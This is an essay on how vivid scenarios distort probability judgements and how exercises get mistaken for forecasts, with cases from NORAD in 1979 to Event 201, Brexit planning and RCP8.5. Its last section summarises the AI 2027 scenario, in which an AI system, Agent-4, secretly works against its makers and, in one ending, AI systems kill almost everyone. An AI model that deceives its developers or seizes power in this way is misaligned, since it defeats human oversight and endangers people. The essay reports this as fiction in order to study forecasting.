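Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students tried to imagine having familiar symptoms such as headaches and aching muscles, and others vague ones such as an inflamed liver. The second group found this difficult and thought they were less likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about it. A well-written scenario about a familiar kind of disaster may therefore worry readers too much, while a confusing one about something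 entirely new could leave them less worried than before.

### Ten likely steps, twenty unlikely stories

Suppose a scenario about the island has ten steps, from a dispute over inspections to a naval battle, and each step has an 80 per cent chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. A reader who finds each step likely may think the battle is about 80 per cent likely too. Even if each step had a 90 per cent chance, the whole scenario would have only a 35 per cent chance. For the whole scenario to reach 50 per cent, each step would need a chance of about 93 per cent.

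Tversky and Kahneman warn that people tend to overestimate the chance of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and underestimate the chance of outcomes that could happen in many ways, each unlikely, such as the plan failing. Most catastrophes are outcomes of the second kind.

Suppose a planner can think of twenty different ways the island could end up in a naval battle. Each has a 1 per cent chance, and no two can happen together, so the chance of a battle by one of these routes is 20 per cent. If a critic shows that one of the routes is impossible, the chance of a battle by the others is 19/99, or still about 19 per cent. The critic may be right that the published story will almost certainly not happen and still be wrong to conclude that the navy need not prepare.

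The probabilities can be added only if the stories are mutually exclusive. If a collision at sea appears in one story and a blockade in another, a future with both would be counted twice, and the true total would be below 20 per cent. Unpacking can also inflate the total. If the planner gives each story 2 per cent when the right figure is 1, the total comes out at 40 per cent.

The multiplication can mislead as well. A sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and slightly underestimating each. If each step in the ten-step story has a true chance of 95 per cent, the whole story has a 60 per cent chance. Someone who puts each step at 80 per cent will get 11 per cent, because the errors multiply. People easily make this mistake when they forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. Firing on a merchant ship is very unlikely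 in an ordinary week, but much less so in a week when two navies are already exchanging threats.

*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reviews the evidence on breaking a judgement into parts and recombining them mathematically. The method makes estimates more consistent with the rules of probability, but in the few studies that checked, it did not make them better calibrated. Estimates are well calibrated when, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. If the estimates for the parts are all biased in the same direction, recombining them makes the bias larger.

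### Tetlock's experts

Political experts also assign too much probability to too many scenarios. In chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. After they had considered the routes to each outcome, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

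Suppose an expert gives a 60 per cent chance to Canada staying as it is, 40 per cent to a looser federation and 30 per cent to Quebec leaving. He should then be willing to pay $60, $40 and $30 for three tickets, each of which pays $100 if its outcome happens. Since only one outcome can happen, he would spend $130 to get back at most $100, and would be certain to lose money. Dividing each figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100 per cent, but we still wouldn't know which of the three he had overrated.

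Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Foxes had generally been the better forecasters in his research, but the scenario exercises inflated their probability estimates more than the hedgehogs'. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss any story that didn't fit their theory, while foxes could see some merit in nearly every story. That is awkward for advocates of scenario planning, because they hope to encourage a fox's willingness to entertain many futures.

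### What happens to planners' confidence

Two experiments with students gave opposite results on whether scenario planning cures overconfidence, as its practitioners often say it does. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes both. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had business students forecast things such as profit margins and market share. After using scenarios, they put wider ranges around their forecasts, a sign of lower confidence. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology students for forecasts five decades ahead, on subjects such as Chicago's murder rate. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none.

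Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects, so either difference might explain why their results conflict. The two studies also measured different things. A student could widen the range around a forecast and still feel more confident that the forecast itself was sensible.

Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affect experienced people making real decisions. They held three workshops for American transport agencies, where executives, carriers and government planners assessed investments such as ports, railways and highways over the next thirty years. Each participant first gave a view of each investment, then spent a morning working in one randomly assigned scenario. In the afternoon, everyone heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

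Average confidence hardly changed in the two workshops that measured it. At an ocean port, it was 81.1 per cent before the scenarios and 81.4 per cent afterwards. But 70 per cent of the individual judgements changed, with increases and decreases largely cancelling out.

After the morning session at the port, participants had changed 288 of their 404 judgements, and the direction of the changes depended partly on the scenario. Overall, 47 per cent of the changed judgements had become more favourable and 53 per cent less favourable. When an investment looked useful in the assigned scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were favourable, and when it looked wasteful, 69 per cent were unfavourable. People who had been completely certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements.

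This matters for anyone who shows officials a single scenario, because these experts were randomly assigned a scenario for the morning and it affected what they thought the port should build. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers counted an investment as useful in a scenario if the people assigned to it had voted for that investment, then compared those same people's opinions, so some connection was almost bound to appear. There was also no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some people might have changed their answers simply because they had spent a day discussing ports.

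In the third workshop, experts chose the least flexible way of investing, a commitment to specific projects, in 65 per cent of cases before seeing several scenarios and in 50 per cent afterwards. Considering several scenarios may therefore encourage planners to keep their options open, even if it doesn't change their overall confidence.

### Best and worst cases together

Many organisations give their planners an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, hoping each will correct the other. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) tested this with 68 business students. The students forecast the next week's sales of six phones and tablets from charts of past demand. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read a pair of scenarios for each product, mildly worded for one group and strongly worded for the other.

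| Forecaster | Average error (units) |
|---|---|
| Students with charts only | 16.9 |
| Students with mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Students with strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The researchers had generated the demand randomly around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. People who read such charts tend to pay too much attention to the latest figure, and the scenarios made this worse. For a fairly steady product, forecasts rose by about 1.1 units for each unit that last week's demand was above average, and by 1.5 units when students also had scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues think students believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one when their chart had just risen, and did the reverse when it had just fallen.

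The scenarios did not correct overconfidence either. Nearly all the students underestimated how much demand could vary, whether or not they had read scenarios, and the strong wording had no more effect than the mild wording. Yet those who had read the scenarios rated them useful, on average above 4 out of 5.

The test was somewhat unfair to scenarios. The numbers were random, so a story about a supplier's problems could only make the forecasts worse. In a real company the supplier might fail, and the story could be useful. But officials in a ministry could easily make the students' mistake. If they receive one peaceful scenario and one violent one after a month of incidents at sea, they may find the violent one more convincing.

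### What reduces the effect

The most successful remedies make people think about numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave the second, narrower group the higher figure. When other students had to estimate the percentage of men over 55 first, 31 per cent made the mistake. When the researchers asked instead for numbers out of 100 men, 25 per cent did. With both changes, the figure fell to 11 per cent.

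A ministry could use this method before anyone reads the blockade scenario. It could ask its staff to picture 1,000 versions of the next decade and write down in how many the neighbour blockades the island, in how many a war breaks out for any reason, and in how many both happen. A person who writes 20, 50 and 60 will probably notice that the last number can't be larger than either of the others. The staff could do the same for the futures in which nothing happens, which would help offset the effect of unpacking only the disasters.

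Training in probability also helps. Between 2011 and 2013, the Good Judgment Project, a university team, competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, the team randomly assigned its forecasters to no training or to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that forecasters trained in scenarios were more accurate than those with no training, and that those trained in probability were more accurate still.

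The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. The scenario course encouraged them to imagine more futures and use decision trees. The differences were small. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier score midway through the time a question was open was 0.40 without training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training. (Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for both outcomes, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those on the scale described earlier.) In the second year the researchers kept only the probability training, and it still improved accuracy.

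The tournament did not directly test vivid stories. Its scenario course included warnings against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one. A persuasive scenario encourages these mistakes, among others, and someone who only reads the scenario gets no such warnings.

Showing people several contrasting scenarios has had mixed results. It made the transport experts more flexible, but it led Tetlock's foxes to give inflated probabilities and worsened the students' sales forecasts. Who writes the scenarios may matter, since Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people became less overconfident after writing their own. They also suggest having one group work on the optimistic case and another on the pessimistic case, so that neither can ignore the case it dislikes, but they haven't tested this.

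### How much of this applies to rare disasters

Very little of this research concerns catastrophes. The closest examples above, the flood that drowns 1,000 people and the break between the superpowers, both come from short questionnaires. The tournament's questions mostly concerned ordinary politics and stayed open for about three months on average. The transport workshops did not measure how likely participants thought their scenarios were.

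One exception is a 2020 survey about Covid, which *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2023) uses to study how people judge a risk that is new to them. On average, people overestimated how many infected people would die, though their answers varied widely. Those who also overestimated the share of Americans with red hair were more pessimistic about the disease. Since red hair has nothing to do with a virus, Bordalo and colleagues suspect that some people imagine rare things more easily than others. Because Covid had already arrived, the survey could not show how a scenario would have changed people's estimates in 2019.

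Very unlikely events also give forecasters little chance to learn. Wright and colleagues point out that American weather forecasters became good at judging the chance of rain because they made forecasts constantly and soon found out whether they were right. A planner who estimates the yearly chance of a blockade might never find out whether the estimate was good. If the ministry prepares for one and none comes, the preparations may have deterred it, or it may never have been likely. Wright and colleagues say that where people can't learn from results, analysts can only make sure that the estimates are consistent with one another.

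A single surprising event can make good training look ineffective. Forecasters in one tournament estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. Such clashes had happened in about a fifth of four-month periods, so the best forecasters began near 20 per cent and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. The trained teams had reasoned soundly but scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people who worked alone.

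Organisers of wargames could test whether their games change players' estimates by asking a randomly chosen half of the players to estimate the chance of the starting condition before play, and the other half afterwards. With enough players over a series of games, a difference between the two groups would show how much playing had changed the estimates, though not which group was closer to the truth.

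## Exercises and planning assumptions that were taken for predictions

Most people in those experiments knew that they were reading a scenario. Outside the laboratory, people usually meet one second-hand, in a headline, a leaked page or an online post, and by then somebody has often removed something that its authors attached to it. Four things tend to go missing:

| What goes missing | What people then believe | Main example |
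|---|---|---|
| The exercise label | The simulated event is really happening | A false missile warning, 1979 |
| The "if" | The authors expect the event | Dark Winter, 2001; Operation Yellowhammer, 2019 |
| The other cases | One case out of several is the expected one | RCP8.5, a climate pathway |
| The order of events | The exercise led to the disaster that came after it | Event 201, 2019 |

Some people drop these details by accident. Others leave them out because the stronger claim helps their side, and a few think the organisers added them as a cover story. A clearer heading would help the first group but probably not the other two.

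### The false alarm at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulation that the staff used for testing. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a memo that the NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they followed the procedures for a real one (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard (*The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, National Security Archive, 2012).

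Officers discovered the mistake by checking the display against the sensors. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly, as well as NORAD's analysis. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Officials noticed the discrepancies in less than a minute and had established within six minutes that there was no attack.

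Accounts differ on how dangerous the incident was. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), officials told NATO allies that no strategic nuclear unit had moved towards a higher alert and that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons. The Americans had a reason to play the incident down, because the allies were about to decide on new missiles for Europe, but Brown told Carter much the same in secret. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, which both documents contradict. Historians also disagree about when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a night-time call telling him that 2,200 missiles were coming. The Archive places the call in this incident, while Kimball places it in another false alarm in June 1980.

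Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a separate $16 million test site followed, so staff no longer had to run tests on the live warning computers. Separating the systems is safer than labelling the data because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the label.

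Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, published in October 2026, describes how a staff using AI assistants could make a similar mistake. In its example, one assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes a response. The commander sees three reports that agree, but all three come from the same invented event. The officers in 1979 could check sensors that the simulation had not affected.

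Outsiders also have to believe the label. The same article describes NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983, during which Soviet forces took unusual precautions. Some Soviet leaders may have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, although a later American intelligence review left it unclear how widespread this fear was.

### Dark Winter and the rate of ten

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior American officials played the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack at Andrews Air Force Base. They learn about the epidemic from briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips in the script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001). After 13 days in the scenario, there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the country was running out of vaccine, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled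 national response* (2002).

The most alarming numbers were a projection. Controllers told the players that 3,000 initial infections could lead to 3 million cases by the fourth generation of the disease, and a million deaths. This was a conditional claim: it assumed that no more vaccine arrived and that nobody brought the spread under control. It also assumed that each patient would infect ten others. A lower rate makes little difference at first, but the gap grows with every generation:

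| Generation | New cases if each patient infects 10 | New cases if each patient infects 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First (the attack) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Second | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Third | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| Fourth | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |

Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert, objected that ten new infections per smallpox case was three times the historical average, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006). Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated* cites researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who found no reliable evidence for an average above two. Across 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, the median was also two, with a range of 0 to 38.

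The organisers had some basis for the rate. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) traces the exercise's premises largely to an outbreak in Yugoslavia, where a single patient infected 38 people. A deliberate attack might also be worse than a natural outbreak. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 2004) argues that planners must allow for an attacker who sprays the virus into the air or alters it genetically.

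These are reasonable grounds for testing a rate of ten in the first generation. That rate is much harder to defend over several generations, because doctors start to isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. Yugoslavia did both on a huge scale, and its outbreak ended after 175 cases. Some of the same organisers assumed a much lower rate in a later exercise, Atlantic Storm. The UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Assumptions* (2005) starts with three new infections per patient and later uses 0.25, at which an outbreak quickly dies out.

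Some accounts of the Dark Winter exercise did not distinguish what the organisers had written from what the players had found out. In December 2001 The Vindicator's *Dark Winter* published a dated list of "results", beginning with 24 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City, which the organisers had chosen before play began. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) opened by describing how the players "watched helplessly" as the disease spread, but they were helpless partly because the script gave them too little vaccine.

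### Did the exercise lead to the vaccination programme?

On 13 December 2002, the US government announced a plan to vaccinate people against smallpox before any attack. The government hoped to reach 10.5 million people in phases, but only about 40,000 civilians received the vaccine. Critics have often blamed the Dark Winter exercise for the plan.

There is good evidence that Dark Winter reached powerful people. Vice President Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the Pittsburgh medical school's magazine. The organisers later moved to Pittsburgh, so the magazine may have had a reason to exaggerate their importance. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, cites the exercise in the notes to Chapter 26 of his memoir. Scientific American reported that the vaccination plan rested partly on "mock scenarios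 and mathematical models" and called Dark Winter the gravest of the outbreak scenarios.

The government might have made the same decision without Dark Winter. The CDC had ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, before the exercise. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, officials worried that Iraq had kept a stock of the virus. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) describes fifteen months of preparation by the CDC and other agencies between the attacks and the program's announcement. Dark Winter probably made the danger easier for leaders to picture, but it was one influence among several.

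### Event 201 and the coronavirus

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a pandemic exercise in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spreads from pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in eighteen months. Ten weeks after the exercise, China reported an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan that turned out to be caused by a new coronavirus.

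The exercise's organisers and their university linked it to the outbreak before conspiracy theorists did. Global Health NOW's *What to Watch for in the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), in a newsletter from the university, reported that the new virus's ability to appear in several countries "wasn't entirely a surprise" to the organisers. On 17 January the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners had used the exercise to support seven recommendations to governments and companies. Their call to action began by stating what the next severe pandemic "will" do. They were campaigning for better preparation, so it was natural to mention an exercise that suddenly looked relevant, but doing so also made the exercise easier to mistake for a forecast.

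A week later the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), because people were asking whether the exercise had predicted the outbreak. The organisers replied that they had "explicitly stated that it was not a prediction". They said they were not now predicting 65 million deaths, and that the inputs for their fictional virus did not resemble the real one. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

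That statement could correct someone who had honestly misunderstood the exercise, but a conspiracy theorist will see the denial as one more thing to explain away. *The 2001 Dark Winter Tabletop Exercise*, an online post, describes Dark Winter as a rehearsal for Event 201, and Event 201 as a simulation that "went 'live' in 2020". But Event 201 came after two deadly coronavirus outbreaks, SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012, which gave its designers an obvious reason to choose another coronavirus. The theorists start the story in October 2019, so the exercise appears to come first.

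The timing is less remarkable than it looks. If organisations around the world held one prominent pandemic exercise a year on average, at random times, the chance of at least one falling in the three months before a given outbreak would be about 22 per cent. If a quarter of the exercises involved a coronavirus, the chance of a coronavirus exercise falling in those months would be about 6 per cent. People noticed this coincidence only after the outbreak had started, and they would have noticed many others just as readily. Plotters would also have had little reason to invite the press and broadcast the exercise live, as the organisers of Event 201 did.

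### Operation Yellowhammer

Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios are meant to be severe, so most should be worse than what actually happens, but the press often treats them as forecasts. In July 2009 the government published a worst case of 65,000 British deaths from swine flu, and newspapers put the figure on their front pages. The eventual death toll was 457, and many readers concluded that the experts had been badly wrong.

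Ten years later, planning assumptions about Brexit were also taken for predictions. Operation Yellowhammer was the UK government's contingency plan for leaving the European Union without a deal on 31 October 2019. The Institute for Government's *Operation Yellowhammer* describes it as planning for the most severe short-term disruption that officials anticipated. The assumptions included a fall of up to 60 per cent in lorry traffic across the Channel, less fresh food in the shops and delays to medicines.

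These outcomes depended on Britain leaving without a deal and on the disruption then being near the worst that officials thought plausible. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that Britain would leave without a deal and, if it did, a 10 per cent chance of disruption that severe. Multiplying these gives a 3 per cent chance of the disruption in the document. A reader who forgot the second condition would have put the risk at 30 per cent, ten times too high, and one who forgot both would have thought the disruption almost certain.

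The wording made both mistakes easy. The published text, the UK Government's *Operation Yellowhammer* (2019), opens with "When the UK ceases to be a member of the EU in October 2019" and continues in the present tense. Planners normally write this way and knew what kind of document it was, but the public had to work that out from a heading that existed in two versions.

The *Sunday Times* had published a leaked copy of *Operation Yellowhammer* on 18 August. After the government published its version, headed "HMG Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions", the newspaper's reporter Rosamund Urwin pointed out that her copy was headed "Base scenario", according to posts reproduced in *Government Publishes Operation Yellowhammer Plans*. The two texts are otherwise very similar. To most people, a base scenario is what will happen unless something changes, so Urwin's readers had good reason to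 take the leaked scenario as the expected outcome.

The contents suggest that the second heading was the accurate one, because the planners assumed severe outcomes in one area after another, as well as unhelpful European governments. Opponents of Brexit suspected instead that ministers had renamed an embarrassing forecast. Ministers had not been straightforward about the document. They had dismissed the leaked copy as out of date, but the official version was dated 2 August, nine days after Boris Johnson became prime minister, and the government was still using the assumptions.

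Ministers released the document on 11 September, in the UK Government's *Government Response to the Humble Address Motion* (2019), because the House of Commons had voted to force them to. The UK Government's *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019), issued the next day, added the missing condition by explaining that officials were preparing for the potential worst-case effects "if the UK leaves the EU without a deal".

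DW's *UK government publishes Brexit worst-case scenario* (2019) had an accurate headline, but its text attributed the shortages to "government projections" and described public disorder as "likely to follow". Dunton (2019), in *Official Yellowhammer document details departments' no-deal Brexit fears*, wrote of departments' "expectations" of food and medicine shortages. Both journalists also used the phrase "worst-case", so they were probably careless about the difference between a worst case and a forecast rather than trying to deceive. BBC's *Brexit* handled this better by describing each planning assumption alongside what the government was doing about it.

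Politicians who wanted to stop a departure without a deal quoted the shortages as the government's own forecast, and those who wanted to leave dismissed the document as scaremongering. The UK then delayed its departure and left the EU in January 2020 with a deal, so nobody found out how accurate the assumptions were.

### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

Climate modellers use scenarios because their projections depend on how much greenhouse gas people will emit over the next century, which nobody can forecast. In 2011 they adopted a set of four, the representative concentration pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the extra heating of the planet by 2100, in watts per square metre. The lowest is RCP2.6, and the highest, RCP8.5, leads to about 4.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by the end of the century. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who introduced the set, wrote that the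 pathways were not forecasts.

Many scientists, journalists and campaigners nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it showed where the world was heading. The phrase came partly from Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who built the pathway and described it in their 2011 paper as a relatively conservative business-as-usual case. They meant a world without climate policy, but they had also assumed a large population, slow growth in incomes and slow technical progress. The pathway's emissions were higher than those in about 90% of the no-policy scenarios then available.

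When modellers reduced the literature to four pathways, they left out the other no-policy scenarios. A researcher who wanted to show what climate policy could achieve would naturally compare the lowest pathway with the highest. The lowest, RCP2.6, leads to about 1.6°C of warming, so the comparison suggests that policy would prevent 2.7°C. If the world is on course for about 2.8°C, as the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 for policies then in place, the correct figure is 1.2°C, less than half as much.

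In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. They pointed out that coal use would have to rise fivefold by 2100 to match it, but had been roughly flat for several years. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total global carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1 per cent of RCP8.5, and that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. However, the close match is weak evidence about 2100, because the four RCPs had barely separated by 2020.

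The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2021 that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 had become unlikely, but it did not rule them out. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who also designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, consider emissions that high implausible now that renewable energy is cheaper and many countries have climate policies. Their new high scenario has lower emissions and is meant to show the top of the plausible range.

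Opponents of climate policy have used the change to argue that scientists' warnings were false. But RCP8.5 can't have failed as a forecast if it was never offered as one, and it became implausible partly because solar power got cheaper. The scenario also had legitimate uses. Its strong signal helps modellers see how the climate responds, and an engineer may want to know whether a sea wall would survive the extreme case. Lower emissions could also cause severe warming if the climate is more sensitive than scientists expect.

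### Hurricane Pam and the opposite mistake

People can also ignore a severe scenario because it is only an exercise. According to Pitt Med, most of those who heard about Dark Winter in the summer of 2001 were not very alarmed, since it was "just a simulation". A few months later, some of them were treating the same script almost as a prophecy.

The best-known example of an unheeded exercise is Hurricane Pam. In July 2004, about 300 officials spent a week in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, planning the response to an imaginary hurricane that floods New Orleans. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, paid for the exercise, and a company called IEM designed it. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. Madhu Beriwal, IEM's president, compared the two for a Senate committee in January 2006, and most of the differences between them were small:

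| | Pam, as the designers assumed | Katrina, as it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wind at landfall | 120 mph | About 125 mph |
| Levees around New Orleans | Water flows over them | Water flows over some, and others collapse |
| Residents who leave before the storm | About a third | 80 to 90 per cent |
| People who lose their homes for a long time | Over a million | Over a million |
| Deaths | Over 60,000 | Fewer than 2,000 |

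Beriwal had an interest in showing that her company's exercise was realistic, but she did not hide its death toll, which was at least thirty times too high. The success of the evacuation explains only part of the gap. If two-thirds of residents stayed behind in the Pam scenario and 10 to 20 per cent did so during Katrina, the scenario put three to seven times as many people in danger. Correcting for that alone would still leave roughly 9,000 to 18,000 deaths, so the designers must also have overestimated how many of the people who stayed would die.

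Pam was a very good basis for planning, though it would be a failure if judged as a forecast of deaths. Officials needed to know that they might have to rescue people from rooftops, move them out of a flooded city and house them for months, and they worked on all of these problems in Baton Rouge.

After Hurricane Katrina, President Bush said on television, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." The Hurricane Pam exercise supports him in a narrow sense, because its designers had water flow over the levees without breaking them, but the city flooded in both cases. Two days before Katrina made landfall, a FEMA briefing compared the storm with Pam and warned that the real damage could be worse, so at least some federal officials took the exercise seriously.

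The larger failure was that officials had not finished the planning. The Senate committee found that FEMA had put off a follow-up session in 2004 because it lacked money for travel. Officials resumed the workshops later and used parts of the draft plan during the storm, including arrangements for search and rescue by boat. But the plan for moving people out of the flooded city was still incomplete in August 2005, although everyone at the Baton Rouge exercise had known that they would need buses. Large numbers of buses did not reach the Superdome, the stadium where more than 20,000 people were sheltering, until three days after the storm.

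## Publishing a dated scenario: the case of AI 2027

Unlike Event 201 and RCP8.5, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about the near future of artificial intelligence published on 3 April 2025, was intended as a forecast as well as a scenario. Its introduction begins with "We predict" and, a few paragraphs later, includes the admission that "much of this is guesswork".

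### The story and the forecasts beside it

Five people wrote AI 2027 for the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had run an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo was already known for this kind of writing through a story about the years to 2026, which he published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He correctly anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but he also anticipated a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

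AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. The early chapters each cover several months, and from January 2027 each covers one. AI systems get better at programming during 2026 and start to speed up AI research. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. By the end of that year the company's systems are better than people at every mental task, and one of them, Agent-4, is secretly working against its makers. A whistleblower tells the press about Agent-4 in October, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

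The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, AI systems come to run the economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and people stay in control, though very few hold much power.

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The authors also published separate forecasts of computing power, security, the goals AI systems might develop, and how soon and how quickly AI would overtake people. A panel beside the story gives figures for each period, such as 38 gigawatts of power for AI worldwide in 2026. They state on the website that their "goal is predictive accuracy".

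Not every sentence of the story is a prediction, though. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland explains that the team tried to choose the most likely version of the big things, such as the year and how far the government would get involved, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, he recalls giving the AI systems' particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

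He also points out a problem with always writing down the likeliest next event. If a dramatic event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who goes month by month will always leave it out, yet the chance that it happens at some point in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 per cent. A scenario written this way would have too few dramatic events, and Lifland thinks AI 2027 may still have too few.

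### The likeliest year and the middle year

Much of the confusion about *AI 2027* comes from two ways of summarising a forecast with one date. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here is an invented forecast for some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
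|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| Later | 48% | |

The mode is 2027, because no other year is more likely. The median is in 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year and also give an 80 per cent chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2027.

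The two dates can also move separately. If the forecaster moved three percentage points from each of 2028 and 2029 to later years, the total by the end of 2029 would fall to 46 per cent. The median would be after 2029, but the mode would still be 2027. A reader who saw "2027" in one article and "2029" in another might think the forecaster had pushed the date back by two years, even though both dates came from the same table.

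### The authors' own dates

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by February 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander's launch post, explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of going at least that fast. In the invented forecast above, that point also falls in 2027.

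The authors use several milestones, and a date for one can't stand in for another:

- A **superhuman coder** can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.
- An **automated coder** is good enough that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The authors consider this a somewhat easier milestone, and they switched to it for their newer forecasts.
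- **AGI** (artificial general intelligence) is, in their usage, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.
- **Superintelligence** is much better than the best people at all of those tasks.

The table shows their medians:

| Milestone | Forecaster | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 | Replaced by automated coder |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | No forecast yet | 2029 |
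| Automated coder | Lifland | No forecast yet | 2032 |
| AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| AGI | Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

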